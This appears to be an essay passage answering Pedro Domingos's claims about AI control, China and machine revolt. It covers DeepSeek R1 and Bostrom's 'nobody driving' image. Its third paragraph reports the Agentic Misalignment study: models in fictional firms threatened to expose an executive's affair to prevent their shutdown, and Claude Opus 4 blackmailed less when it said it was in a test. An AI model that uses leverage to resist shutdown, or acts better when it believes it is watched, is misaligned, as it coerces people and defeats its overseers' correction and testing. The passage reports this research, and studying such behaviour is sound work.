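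The interviewer returned to politics by asking whether, in the long run, it was about who controls the machines. "Exactly," said Domingos, and he ended by asking whether we or Xi would be steering the major algorithms. This doesn't quite follow from what he had just said. If people give up control because they trust the machine more than themselves, perhaps nobody is steering, not even Xi. Bostrom had described that possibility in the interview with his publisher, which Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* reprints. He compared humanity to a school bus full of quarrelling children, speeding down a mountain road with nobody driving.

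Domingos also thought it "entirely conceivable" that China would be ahead by 2025, a forecast he took from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The forecast proved wrong for the models themselves, though China came close. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone can download. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company reported benchmark scores in mathematics and programming close to those of OpenAI's o1, whose full version OpenAI had released only the month before. These scores do not measure how much a government uses AI to watch its citizens, which was the interviewer's main concern.

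The claim that machines will not turn on people looks weaker than it did in 2018. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model with access to company email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the shutdown. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, but explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced the blackmail without stopping it. This was hardly a revolt, but the models did not simply stay within the limits people had set. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's models, also blackmailed far less often when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good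 behaviour outside one. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, considers fears of extinction exaggerated, while Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, told the BBC in December 2024 that he saw a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. Hinton's personal estimate could be far too high, but Domingos did not give Der Spiegel the argument that his flat denial would need.
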